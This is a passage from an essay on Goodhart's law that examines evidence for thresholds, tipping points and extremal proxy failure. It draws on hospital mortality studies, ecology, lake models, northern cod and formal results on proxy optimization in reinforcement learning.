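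So a smooth curve for a whole population doesn't rule out thresholds in its members. A straight line is harder to explain this way. The slope of the average curve is b times the share of departments past their thresholds, so it stays constant only over a range that contains no department's threshold. Pandora's listeners could produce a straight line because each listener who quits is a sudden loss, whereas harm in these departments builds up from zero.

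In *The association between mechanical ventilator compatible bed occupancy and mortality risk*, Wilde, Mellan and colleagues (2021) studied intensive care patients with COVID-19 in England. According to a University of Exeter press release, the risk of death rose linearly with occupancy and nearly doubled between empty and full units. One of the researchers said they could not be sure that crowding was the cause. If the relationship is linear throughout, it counts against a threshold in these units. Intensive care in a pandemic may have little slack to use up, or the data may have been too noisy to distinguish a straight line from a gentle curve.

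### The Swiss hospitals

A study of more than 1.1 million cases in 102 Swiss hospitals appears to show directly that thresholds differ. In *Excessive bed occupancy in hospitals leads to rising mortality*, an article for the University of Basel, Niggli reports that the bed occupancy above which the risk of death rises varies by hospital, from 42.1% to 95.9%, and that small hospitals reach their threshold much sooner than large ones.

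The way the researchers chose these figures undermines that reading. They set each hospital's cut-off at the 85th percentile of its own daily occupancy, the level it exceeds on the busiest 15% of days (Sharma, 2021, *INVEstigating Safety Tipping points in Swiss hospitals*). Every hospital has such a level, whether or not more patients die above it. A small hospital that is usually 60% full will have a low cut-off for that reason alone. The researchers tried other percentiles and the 85th fitted best, but each time they applied the same percentile to all the hospitals. They never estimated where the risk begins to rise in any particular hospital.

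The study does support the claim that crowding is harmful. Each additional day above the cut-off raised the odds of dying within 14 days by about 2% (confidence interval 1% to 3%). Sharma also corrected for a feedback that the German study had not addressed, in which one day's crowding affects how many patients leave and therefore how crowded the next day is. But the study only compared days above the cut-off with days below it. The busiest days would also be the most dangerous if harm rose in a straight line from the first patient, so the comparison doesn't show whether harm begins at a threshold or rises steadily. Kuntz and colleagues had made the same objection to earlier hospital studies that divided occupancy into high and low.

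### The search for thresholds in ecology

The most serious challenge to thresholds comes from ecology, where many environmental policies assume they exist. In *On using thresholds in addressing environmental change*, the ecologist Helmut Hillebrand recalls that most of the experiments he and his colleagues ran as young researchers seemed to show gradual responses. In 2020 he and eight co-authors published a much larger test. They pooled 36 meta-analyses, each combining many studies of one question, and obtained 4,601 measured effects of pressures such as warming, fertilizer and fishing.

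Most of the researchers who collected these data were not looking for thresholds, so they were less likely to have published only the cases where they found one. Many of the experiments also applied more pressure than ecosystems experience today, which makes it harder to argue that the thresholds lie just beyond the data.

In 23 of the 36 meta-analyses, Hillebrand's team found that the effects changed as pressure increased. They then looked for a change in how widely the effects varied, because ecosystems should start to differ more once some have crossed a threshold. The spread changed in eight, but only three of those fitted a threshold: the effects of land use on mammals, of warming on corals and of fertilizer on soil microbes. In the other five, the spread either narrowed or widened only at the most extreme pressure. Finally, they checked whether the effects fell into two separate groups,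 as they would if ecosystems had switched from one state to another, and found no such split in any of the 36.

To see what their tests could detect, the researchers created artificial data with known thresholds. The tests worked well on clean data. But co-author Julian Merder said in a University of Oldenburg press release that once the team added moderate random variation, "the thresholds become undetectable". The variation represented, among other things, ecosystems crossing their thresholds at different pressures, as the departments do in the averaging example. The team gives a more favorable account in its published methods, where it says two of the three tests remained reliable up to a moderate level of noise. But one of those two also responds to gradual change, so it can't identify a threshold by itself.

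The simulations weaken the case against thresholds as well as the case for them. If the tests would miss most thresholds in realistic data, finding few is weak evidence about how many exist. Hillebrand writes that the journal's reviewers raised this point and that the authors made their interpretation more cautious in response. The study does show that thresholds are hard to locate by pooling data from many ecosystems.

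Hillebrand's team also defined a threshold differently, as a pressure at which the response is discontinuous. That is closer to a tipping point than to the pattern in the German hospitals, where the risk starts to climb without a jump. Harm that follows b·max(0, p − p₀) need not fall into two groups, and if every ecosystem had the same p₀ and b, the spread of harm would not change either. The absence of two groups is therefore weak evidence against this kind of threshold.

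Some ecosystems also changed more than fivefold under even the weakest pressures, which is hard to reconcile with a buffer that protects every ecosystem up to some threshold. Part of this may be chance, because the team ignored the direction of each change when calculating its size, so random ups and downs added up instead of cancelling out.

### The reply and the answer to it

In 2021 four other researchers published a reply defending thresholds. They pointed to extensive evidence from individual ecosystems, which a failure to find thresholds in pooled data does not overturn. They also argued that knowing a threshold exists can be useful even when its location is unknown. They noted that in behavioural experiments, people who knew a shared resource had a threshold held back enough to avoid crossing it. A government can also set a limit on pollution or fishing by deciding how much damage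 is acceptable, whether or not a threshold exists.

Hillebrand and his co-authors agreed that some ecosystems have thresholds, but answered that a list of positive cases doesn't show how common thresholds are, because studies that look for one and find none are unlikely to be published. They added that the participants in the experiments knew there was a threshold, which managers of real ecosystems rarely do. Their most practical objection was that people treat limits as targets. When scientists give a range for a sustainable catch, fishing quotas end up near the top of it, and farmers use the maximum permitted amount of pesticide even where half would be enough.

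Any optimizer can be expected to behave like this. With a known threshold at p = 2, the restaurant owner did best to go to exactly 2, which left no margin for error. Now suppose the owner isn't sure where the threshold is and has to choose a level in advance. One more step brings in 3 for certain and does 4 in harm if the owner has already passed the threshold, so the expected harm is 4 times the chance of having passed it. The owner should keep going until that chance reaches 3/4. If harm past the threshold rose by 12 per step, the owner should stop when the chance reaches 1/4. An unknown threshold is therefore a reason for caution only when the harm beyond it is steep compared with the gain, so anyone who wants to use a threshold without locating it still needs to know roughly how steep the harm is.

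### Mussels under two pressures

Carrier-Belleau, Pascal and colleagues (2023), in *Tipping point arises earlier under a multiple-stressor scenario*, object that Hillebrand's team looked at one pressure at a time, while most aquatic habitats face several. They kept 15 zebra mussels in each of 130 tanks for two months. The tanks received 13 different amounts of fertilizer, and half also got a weekly dose of salt water.

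Without the salt, the segmented regression had a break at 70 grams of fertilizer, beyond which more mussels died (Davies test, p = 0.003). With the salt, it had two breaks, at about 27 and 84 grams. Carrier-Belleau and colleagues conclude that a second pressure lowers the threshold.

Their results, however, suggest that the harm began before the first break, which came at about 27 grams. With the salt, deaths rose from the lowest doses up to that break, then fell, and rose again after about 84 grams. The early rise fits the idea that both pressures draw on one buffer. A mussel in salt water spends energy keeping its salt balance, which may leave it too little to cope with even a small amount of fertilizer. The fall in deaths between the two breaks does not fit that idea. Carrier-Belleau and colleagues suggest that the fertilizer may have helped the mussels by increasing their food.

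If pressures share buffers, that would help explain why thresholds disappear in pooled data. Two lakes with identical wildlife would have different fertilizer thresholds if one was also warmer or saltier, and averaging over many such lakes would blur their separate thresholds into a gradual curve.

The threshold in the tanks also depended on time. All the deaths came in the last week, as would be expected if a stock were running down, so an experiment that ended a week earlier would have found no harm at any dose. The 70-gram limit therefore applies to two months of exposure and perhaps not to three.

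Carrier-Belleau and colleagues call the break a tipping point, partly because the death rates fell into distinct groups when they pooled the data from all the doses. A steep but reversible rise would also produce distinct groups, since tanks below the break would have few deaths and tanks above it many. To tell the two apart, they would have had to reduce the fertilizer in some tanks and see whether the deaths stopped.

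## The case that harm jumps and does not reverse

After a tipping point, unlike a threshold, the harm stays when pressure returns to its old level. The mussel experiment did not test whether this happens. Lasting harm may mean that the system has moved into a second stable state, which its own feedback maintains.

*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) lists five signs of a tipping point: an abrupt change, a reinforcing feedback, a gradual rise in pressure, states that fall into separate groups, and hysteresis. A steep threshold can show the first four, so only hysteresis distinguishes it from a tipping point.

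### How feedback produces two stable states

A feedback is reinforcing when a change causes more of the same change. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, give the example of tropical forest and savanna. A closed canopy shades out grass and stays moist, so fire rarely spreads. In open savanna, grass grows everywhere, dries out each year and burns, which keeps the forest from returning. Land with the same moderate rainfall can therefore remain either forest or savanna, depending on which it was before.

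A shallow lake beside farmland has a similar feedback. Farmers use fertilizer to raise their yields, and some of its phosphorus washes into the lake, where it feeds algae that cloud the water. Crop yield is the proxy, the inflow of phosphorus is the optimization pressure, and the clarity of the lake is the omitted variable. A standard model follows the amount of phosphorus in the water, x:

dx/dt = a − b·x + x²/(1 + x²)

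The left side is the rate at which x changes. On the right, a is the inflow from farming, b·x is the phosphorus the lake loses as water flows out and particles settle, and the last term is the phosphorus that mud on the lake bed releases back into the water. Rotting algae use up the oxygen near the bed, and mud without oxygen releases more phosphorus, which feeds more algae. The release is tiny in clear water, rises fastest when x is about 0.6, and then levels off. All quantities are in scaled units.

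The lake can settle only where inflow plus release equals removal. With b = 0.55 and a = 0.06, this happens at three values of x: 0.15, 0.66 and 1.12. The lowest is a stable clear state and the highest is a stable turbid state. The middle value is the boundary between them, so a lake that starts below 0.66 ends up clear and one that starts above it ends up turbid.

The table shows where the lake settles if farmers slowly raise the inflow from 0 to 0.10 and then slowly lower it. The last column gives how long a clear lake takes to recover halfway from a small disturbance.

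| Inflow, a | Phosphorus, inflow rising | Phosphorus, inflow falling | Time to recover halfway, clear lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.5 |
| 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.8 |
| 0.06 | 0.15 | 1.12 | 2.6 |
| 0.08 | 0.26 | 1.26 | 7.8 |
| 0.10 | 1.37 | 1.37 | no clear state |

As the inflow rises, the clear state and the boundary move towards each other. Near a = 0.083 they meet and disappear, leaving only the turbid state. If the inflow then falls, the lake stays turbid until the inflow drops below about 0.047. Farmers could have kept the lake clear by holding the inflow just below 0.083, but once it has turned turbid, they have to cut the inflow to 43% below that level to get the clear water back.

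Whether the lake has a tipping point depends on b, the removal rate. If b is above about 0.65, removal always rises faster than release as phosphorus builds up, so each inflow has only one steady level of phosphorus and the harm is reversible. Between 0.5 and 0.65, the lake has a tipping point but recovers if the inflow falls far enough. Below 0.5, a turbid lake stays turbid even at zero inflow. With b = 0.45, for example, the mud alone can hold phosphorus at 1.6 after all farming stops. A reinforcing feedback therefore does not show that harm is irreversible unless it is strong enough relative to removal.

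The model also shows that a lake can tip while the inflow stays the same. At a = 0.06, a flood that adds a little over 0.5 to the phosphorus in the water carries a clear lake past the boundary. At a = 0.08, an extra 0.17 is enough. More farming therefore does damage that does not show up in clarity measurements, because the water is still fairly clear while the shock needed to tip the lake has shrunk by two thirds. At a = 0.06, a single treatment that lowers phosphorus from 1.12 to below the boundary at 0.66 would restore the clear state with no cut in farming.

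### Raising the pressure without ever lowering it

Suppose the lake's manager has only seen the inflow rise, in steps of 0.02. The readings are 0, 0.04, 0.09, 0.15 and 0.26, which curve upwards gently. Extending the last step forecasts 0.38 at a = 0.10, but the true value is 1.37.

Even after the jump, the manager can't tell from measurements taken while the inflow was rising whether returning it to its earlier level would reverse the change. In a lake with b = 0.66, which has no second stable state, raising the inflow from 0.10 to 0.12 takes phosphorus from 0.22 to 0.33, and the next step takes it to 0.83. That also looks like a jump, but this lake would clear again as soon as the inflow went back to 0.12.

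The jump may also come long after its cause. If b is again 0.55 and the inflow rises from 0.083 to 0.084, just past the tipping point, the clear state no longer exists. But inflow and release exceed removal by so little that phosphorus rises only from 0.32 to 0.40 over the next 100 time units. A manager who checked the lake during that period would probably conclude that an inflow of 0.084 was safe. Cutting the inflow to 0.08 at the end of those 100 units would still save the lake. About a dozen time units later, phosphorus passes the boundary for an inflow of 0.08, and the same cut would be too late.

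Raising the pressure one step at a time protects an optimizer only if each step lasts long enough for the system to settle, and systems near a tipping point settle very slowly.

### Adding predators to a lake

Real lakes are harder to interpret than the model, and the dispute over Hillebrand's results showed that pooled data from many ecosystems cannot settle the matter. In *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science to effectively influence policy*, Norberg, Blenckner and colleagues (2022) count that dispute among ecology's "locked-in" debates. Some ecologists have therefore changed whole lakes on purpose.

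Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, studied two neighbouring lakes over the summers of 2008 to 2010. The first had many small plankton-eating fish and only 39 adult largemouth bass, a predator. The researchers added 12 bass to it in 2008 and another 30 in 2009. They left the second lake, where bass already dominated the food web, unchanged as a reference so that they could distinguish the effects of adding bass from those of weather.

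The bass then bred, and by late August 2009 the lake had about 1,280 young bass, which began to eat the smaller fish as they grew. The small fish hid near the shore and formed shoals, and by August 2010 they had become about as scarce as in the reference lake. Plankton and algae fluctuated strongly during the change, then also came to resemble those in the reference lake. The 42 added fish reorganized the food web mostly through their offspring.

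Floating sensors measured chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, every five minutes. In 2009 and early 2010, chlorophyll levels varied much more in the changing lake than in the reference lake, and at times they hardly returned to normal after a disturbance. Carpenter and colleagues had predicted both signs, which appeared more than a year before the change was complete.

This is good evidence that a lake can show measurable warning signs, but weaker evidence of a tipping point. The warnings came while the food web was already changing, so a manager who waited for them might have acted too late. The researchers didn't know which mechanism had produced the change. They also didn't remove the extra bass to see whether the old food web would return, and Carpenter and colleagues name reversibility as a key question for later experiments. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect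 early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter says that such shifts "tend to be hard to reverse", but that judgement rests on other work.

Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes report hysteresis in Australian rangelands, where recovery needed better conditions than those under which the vegetation had collapsed. O'Brien and colleagues looked for hysteresis in long-term plankton records from nine lakes, treating plant and animal plankton separately. They compared plankton numbers with a combined measure of temperature, nitrate and phosphorus, and classified the change as a tipping point in four of the 18 cases. Because they had no experiments, they describe these classifications as a best guess. Many of the other records showed abrupt changes that did not match any gradual change in conditions.

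### Critical slowing down

The warnings in the lake experiment come from critical slowing down. Near a tipping point, the forces that return a system to its stable state weaken, so it recovers more slowly from small shocks. In the model lake, the time to recover halfway rises from 1.3 at zero inflow to 7.8 at an inflow of 0.08, and to about 25 at 0.083. The amount of phosphorus changes much less over the same range, so recovery time can reveal an approaching tipping point when the level of harm doesn't.

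Researchers can seldom shock a lake and time its recovery, but natural disturbances leave traces in ordinary measurements. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping points and cascading transitions*, derive two of them. Let λ be the rate at which a small disturbance changes, which is negative in a stable state and approaches zero at the tipping point. If random shocks of size σ arrive at every time step, then:

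correlation between successive readings ≈ e^λ

variance = σ²/(1 − e^(2λ))

As λ approaches zero, each reading resembles the previous one more closely, and shocks accumulate faster than they fade. In the model lake, raising the inflow from 0.02 to 0.08 increases the correlation from 0.62 to 0.91 and almost quadruples the variance. Much of the method's appeal is that people can calculate both numbers without knowing the lake's equation.

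Outside models and controlled experiments, the warning signs have a poor record. Fang and colleagues summarize a test by Burthe and others on 126 sets of data from seas and fresh waters. For variance, 9% of the results were correct warnings, 53% were false alarms and 38% were changes that came without a warning. These add up to 100%, so they leave out the cases in which nothing happened and no warning came. On these figures, about one warning in seven was right, and about four changes in five came without a warning. Correlation between readings did only slightly better. In the nine lakes, O'Brien and colleagues also found that most indicators did no better than chance. Combining several kinds of plankton helped a little, but a machine-learning model built for the purpose performed poorly.

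Some of these failures don't count against the theory, because many abrupt changes aren't the kind of tipping point it describes. A single large shock can push a system across the boundary while λ is still far from zero, as the flood does in the model lake. A system can also leave its stable state without slowing down first if pressure rises faster than it can adjust. Such warnings are therefore least likely to help when an optimizer increases the pressure quickly.

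Warning signs can also be false alarms. Variance rises when the weather becomes more variable, and fishing makes fish numbers fluctuate more even in a stock that is nowhere near collapse. Systems can also recover more slowly from disturbances before a change that is gradual and reversible. Timing is another problem. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) analyses simple systems with several interacting variables and finds that the usual signs may appear only very close to the tipping point.

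Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, tested whether temperature can warn that a honeybee colony will collapse, using readings taken every 20 minutes in ten hives. Parasitic mites infested five of the colonies, which later collapsed. Beekeepers treated the other five, which survived. Variance and correlation often rose in the hives that later collapsed, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in the healthy ones, so they were of little use as warnings. On a scale where 1 means an indicator separates the two groups perfectly and 0.5 means it does no better than a coin toss, variance scored 0.53 and correlation 0.38 with the 20-minute data. A fall in average temperature did best, at 0.66.

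Ten hives are too few to estimate these scores precisely, but a simulation supports the same conclusion. Proverbio and colleagues modeled a colony under slowly rising stress and found no lasting significant warning in a year of data. One emerged only with about 1,600 days of data. In that model, the colony shrinks steadily to nothing as more foragers die, with no sudden drop from a healthy size. Critical slowing down is therefore a sign of lost stability, and can't by itself show that harm will jump or that it will persist.

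### The collapse of northern cod

The northern cod fishery off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland is the most famous candidate for a tipping point caused by an optimizer. Foreign trawlers fished the cod heavily in the 1960s. After Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles in 1977, its managers aimed to take roughly a fifth of the fishable stock each year, and they expected the cod to recover at that rate. By the late 1980s the annual catch limit exceeded 250,000 tonnes.

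To convert a fifth of the stock into tonnes, the managers had to estimate the stock's size from research surveys and commercial catch rates (how much fish a trawler caught per hour). Catch rates stayed high during the 1980s while the stock was in trouble, so the estimates were far too high. If an estimate is twice the true figure, a plan to take 20% of the fish takes 40%.

Fisheries scientists call this pattern hyperstability. Cod gather in dense shoals, and crews go where the shoals are. When the stock shrinks, the remaining fish may crowd into fewer places, where each hour of trawling still fills the net. A common formula for the catch rate is:

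catch rate = q·N^β

N is the number of fish, q measures how effective the boats are, and β is 1 if the catch rate falls in proportion to the stock. If β is 0.2, a stock that has lost 90% of its fish still gives 63% of the old catch rate. If better equipment meanwhile makes each hour of fishing 60% more effective, the catch rate doesn't fall at all. The managers were tracking the stock, but one of their main measures of it came from the fishing itself.

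A fixed catch can also make a decline accelerate. Suppose a stock of 1 million tonnes of fish grows by 20% a year and boats take 250,000 tonnes a year. The stock shrinks by 50,000 tonnes in the first year and 179,000 in the eighth, and in the ninth there are too few fish left to fill the quota. The decline accelerates because the quota takes a larger share of the stock as it shrinks, though the final drop looks like a tipping point in the fish population itself. If fishing stopped at any time before the last fish was gone, the stock would start growing by 20% a year again.

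In July 1992 the Canadian government closed the commercial cod fishery for what it expected to be two years, putting some 30,000 people out of work. The stock stayed very low for well over a decade. *Resilience and Resource Management* (Brown and Williams, 2015) still listed Atlantic cod among the systems that had crossed into another state, with stocks that "never recovered".

That description no longer fits the northern cod. In 2023 government scientists revised their assessment and lowered the cutoff for the "critical" zone, the most endangered category, which moved the stock out of it. The government ended the moratorium in 2024 with a commercial limit of 18,000 tonnes. The limit rose to 38,000 tonnes in 2025 and 59,000 in 2026, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026). The department puts the total harvest rate at 12% and says the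 stock is in the "healthy zone" for the first time since the moratorium. The department sets the reference levels that define these zones, so the label doesn't show that the stock has returned to its size before the heavy fishing of the 1960s.

Nearby stocks have done worse. In May, Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026) placed both the south coast and the northern Gulf cod in the critical zone. In November, Ardis (2026) reported in *South Coast Cod Stock Deep in Critical Zone* that the future of the south coast's commercial fishery was still in doubt.

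### A second stable state, or conditions that stayed bad

On the tipping-point reading, overfishing shrank the cod stock below the size at which it could easily replace itself. According to Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, fish in a very small stock may find fewer mates, spawning groups may break up and shoals may protect their members less well, so each adult leaves fewer surviving young. Low numbers then keep the stock small, as phosphorus in the mud keeps a lake turbid.

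The recovery is consistent with this reading, because a model lake with b = 0.55 also recovers once the inflow drops well below the level that tipped it, and the moratorium cut cod fishing to a small fraction of its former level. But the recovery does rule out, at least for this stock, the permanent collapse that a model lake undergoes when b is below 0.5.

A second stable state is not the only possible explanation for why the cod stock stayed small. Around 1990 the water was unusually cold, and the capelin, a small fish that is the cod's main prey, collapsed at about the same time. If the sea could feed fewer cod for the next two decades, the stock would have stayed small whether it had started large or small. Fisheries and Oceans Canada calls capelin "one of the most important factors in the stock's health". Fishing never stopped completely either, since the government allowed smaller fisheries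 during parts of the moratorium. A catch of 5,000 tonnes is only 0.5% of a stock of a million tonnes, but 10% of a stock of 50,000 tonnes.

On this reading, the usual test for hysteresis was never carried out. When fishing eased, the temperature and food supply did not also return to their earlier levels, so the stock's low level and slow recovery under light fishing can't by themselves decide between the two accounts.

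Warning signals don't settle the question either. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes report that analysts who studied data from 1960 to 1992 found rising variance and correlation in the decade before the cod collapsed. A later analysis could not distinguish these trends from chance. The first analysts had also chosen the cod because they knew it had collapsed, and a search among known collapses will find some rising trends by chance.

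The number of surviving young per adult cod would be better evidence. If there is a second stable state, that number should fall as the stock shrinks, even among years with similar temperatures, capelin and predators. If poor conditions were to blame, it should follow the capelin and the temperature, and a small stock in a good year should grow at least as fast as a large one, because its members compete less for food. A stock escaping from a second state should also start growing faster once it passes a certain size, whereas one held back by poor conditions should do so when conditions improve, whatever its size.

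The most direct test would compare years before and after the collapse that had the same harvest rate, food supply and temperature. If the population has two stable states, a large stock would hold steady under conditions in which a small one failed to grow. If it has only one, large and small stocks would move towards the same size. Such years may be hard to find for northern cod, because heavy fishing, cold water and the loss of capelin came so close together. Neighbouring stocks of different sizes could provide some of the missing comparisons, provided that scientists account for differences in food supply and current fishing pressure.

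The rising quotas will add a new kind of evidence, because fishing pressure is now increasing on a stock that has grown back. That evidence will be useful only if the stock estimates come from research surveys, since commercial catch rates could stay high through a second decline too.

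## The case that correlations fail at the extreme

In the cod fishery, catch rates stayed high after most of the fish had gone, so a measure the managers trusted failed when they most needed it. Any proxy can fail this way outside the range where people have checked it. When optimization pushes the proxy out of that range, Manheim and Garrabrant call the failure extremal Goodhart. The name refers to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control.

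There is reason to expect correlations to fail at the extreme, because people learn from ordinary conditions which proxies to trust, and a strong optimizer looks for unusual results.

### The milder failure that noise produces

Suppose a company hires people based on a test. Applicants' ability, V, has a standard deviation of 10 points. The score is U = V + X, where X is luck, with a standard deviation of 5. If ability and luck are independent and normally distributed, ability accounts for 100/(100 + 25), or 80%, of the variance in scores. An applicant who scores 10 points above average then has an expected ability 8 points above average, and one who scores 30 points above average has an expected ability 24 points above average.

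This is regressional Goodhart. Selecting for high scores also selects for luck, so the winners disappoint. But the shortfall is a steady 20% of the score, and expected ability never stops rising. The company should still hire the top scorer, and if it wants to know how good that person really is, it can set a second test with unrelated errors. (Heavy-tailed luck can change this result.)

Height and basketball show the difference between the two failures. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but a randomly chosen seven-foot man in his twenties would probably not be good enough to play professionally. This is the regressional failure, which occurs because height is only part of what makes a good player. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. A line fitted to ordinary players would predict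 that he was superb, but that prediction is wrong because the trend itself does not extend to people of his height.

### Two ways to leave the familiar range

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal failures into two kinds. In the kind they call model insufficiency, one relation holds everywhere, but people have learned only a simplified version of it. Suppose the true relation is:

V = U − 0.01·U³

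For values of U from 0 to 2, the cubic term never exceeds 0.08. If each measurement of V is off by about 0.1, a few readings will look like the straight line V = U. At U = 6 the line predicts 6, but the true value is 3.84, which is close to its maximum. The true value falls to 0 at U = 10 and −5.28 at U = 12.

The human taste for sugar may have a similar origin. Where sugar was scarce, eating more of it nearly always helped, so there was no selection against an unlimited taste for it.

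The other kind is a change of regime, in which the relation itself differs beyond some point. Wadlow is an example, since he grew so tall because of a pituitary gland disorder, while most tall people are tall for other reasons. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed, whose relation to height changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. An engineer who keeps choosing greater heights to get more wind will eventually choose one above the layer where the learned relation holds.

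An optimizer can, in principle, protect itself against model insufficiency by measuring more precisely. With errors of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the bend in the cubic relation is already visible at U = 2. Precision doesn't help with a change of regime, because the data from below the change contain no trace of it, so the engineer has to know some meteorology to anticipate it.

### When the edge of the possible decides

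A correlation can also fail because some combinations of proxy and true value can't occur. Let the proxy U and the true value V each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.8. Suppose also that U² + V² can't exceed 16, so every option lies within a circle of radius 4. An optimizer draws options at random and keeps the one with the highest U.

| Highest U found | Draws it typically takes | Average V at that U, without the circle | Average V at that U, inside the circle |
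|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 50 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 3.5 | 200,000 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 3.9 | 2 billion | 3.1 | 0.7 |

Without the circle, only the regressional failure occurs, and V keeps rising by 0.8 for each point of U. Inside the circle, V rises at first but starts to fall when U is about 3. The circle narrows towards its right-hand edge, so an option with a very high U cannot also have a high V. At U = 4, V can only be 0. By then the boundary alone determines which option wins, and the correlation has no effect.

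Ordinary data would barely show the problem, because the circle removes only about 3 options in 1,000 from the original distribution and lowers the correlation from 0.8 to about 0.79.

The result is consistent with the counting argument about selection, which shows that best-of-n can make a bad outcome at most n times more likely. When n is 2 billion, that limit is high enough for an extremely rare outcome to become the usual one. But the table also shows how many random draws this takes. An optimizer that can move step by step towards a higher U reaches the edge much sooner.

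### A budget with idle units

Suppose a school has 10 units of staff time. It spends 2 on reading, which the government tests, and 3 on music, which nobody tests. The other 5 are idle. Call the time for reading A and the time for music B, and let the true value be:

V = ln A + ln B

The logarithm means that each doubling of either subject adds the same amount, 0.69. The school tries to raise A.

| Reading, A | Music, B | Idle | V |
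|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 1.79 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 3.04 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.01 |

Up to A = 7, the extra reading time comes out of idle time. Music time doesn't change, so every gain in reading raises true value. After that, each extra unit of reading replaces a unit of music. The eighth unit of reading adds 0.13 to V, but the lost unit of music takes away 0.41, so V starts to fall as soon as the idle time is gone.

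If the proxy U in U = V + X is ln A, the error X is −ln B. The error stays at −1.10 while A goes from 2 to 7, so the proxy tracks the true value V perfectly over that range. The error then rises to 0 at A = 9 and 2.30 at A = 9.9. Someone who studied the school while it still had idle time would find a perfect correlation between ln A and V, and a larger sample from the same period would only confirm it. The timetable would have been more informative because it shows how much idle time is left.

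The harm to music follows a threshold pattern, with idle time as the buffer, except that the harm accelerates beyond the threshold. If the school gives the time back, V recovers.

The reversal doesn't depend on idle time, either. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content-recommendation system had no idle attention, but its total still rose before it fell, because the omitted attributes started much higher than the proxy attributes. A correlation can therefore hold at moderate pressure either because the proxy attributes can still increase without reducing the omitted ones or because the proxy attributes started out much lower.

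### What the theorem assumes

The budget example illustrates a general result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. If an optimizer settles on the state that is best for its proxy, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible value. To prove this for the school, suppose it has settled while still teaching some music. It could then move a little of that time to reading, which would raise the proxy, so it had not reached the best state for its proxy.

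This argument holds only if every attribute draws on a shared limit, the proxy always rises with the attributes it includes, and the optimizer can keep going until it reaches the maximum. It fails if the law guarantees an hour of music, or if the head teacher stops trying to raise test scores before they reach the maximum.

Driving music to its minimum need not be a disaster, which is why the larger theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, on unlimited losses of true utility, also needs its conditions on how utility behaves and how far an omitted attribute can fall. One way to meet the condition on utility, given some technical requirements, is for each attribute to yield less and less utility per unit of the shared resource as it grows, with the yield tending to zero. Logarithms have this property. (The school isn't strictly an instance of the theorem, because the logarithm of zero is undefined,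 but V does fall without limit as music approaches zero.)

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, close enough to the starting point, raising the proxy raises true utility, provided the proxy contains the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resource and the optimizer doesn't waste resources. So in their model, optimizing a well-chosen proxy follows the extremal pattern, helping at first and eventually doing harm.

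Philosophers have questioned how much the larger theorem explains. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that it describes only what would happen if the omitted attributes could fall far enough. In one of Neth's examples, the world contains happiness, x, and beauty, y. Neither can go below zero, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True utility is x + y, but the proxy is x alone. Maximizing the proxy produces about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. A world that began with 3 units of each drops from a utility of 6 to about 4.25. But a world that began with 2 of each rises from 4 to about 4.25, because its beauty could fall by only 2 units.

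The theorem also requires true utility to have no lower limit. Neth considers this implausible, since optimizing a proxy can clearly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. If true utility in the example is an S-shaped function of x + y that never goes below 0, the theorem no longer applies. But the optimizer does exactly what it did before, and the world that began with 3 of each still ends up worse off.

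Neth proposes a simpler condition, called Actual Balance. It holds when some attribute that the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and any possible world with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than today's. Under this condition, an optimizer that drives omitted attributes to their minimum eventually makes things worse. The condition comes close to assuming this conclusion, but people can judge case by case whether it holds. For example, most parents could say whether a school with no music at all would be worse than the present one, whatever its reading scores.

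Both versions of the argument describe where the optimizer ends up, but neither gives the shape of the curve. Neth points out that nothing follows about how quickly the optimizer gets there. Actual Balance is even compatible with utility falling from the first step. In the school example, utility rises and then falls because of the particular starting point and function. The theorem therefore supports a warning about the extreme, but doesn't show how far away the extreme is.

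Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest forbidding the optimizer to change the omitted attributes. With music fixed at 3 units, the school would stop at A = 7 with a V of 3.04. They also suggest revising the proxy regularly, and show that combining the two methods can reach the best possible state. Neth replies that both methods require people to measure the attributes that were too hard to measure in the first place. A less demanding rule is to stop when things start getting worse overall, but it works only if people notice the decline in time. Pandora needed more than a year of data to see the full effect of its ads.

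### An optimizer that runs into a wall

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain how the same reversal can occur even when the value function, unlike the school's, has no diminishing returns. Reinforcement learning trains software to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. Karwowski and colleagues describe each possible way of behaving by how often it takes each action in each situation. Together, these possibilities form a solid shape with flat sides, and any reward function corresponds to a direction across it. The proxy and the true reward point in different directions.

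If the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees, moving straight along the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. Both keep rising until the optimizer hits a side of the shape. It then slides along that side in whichever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

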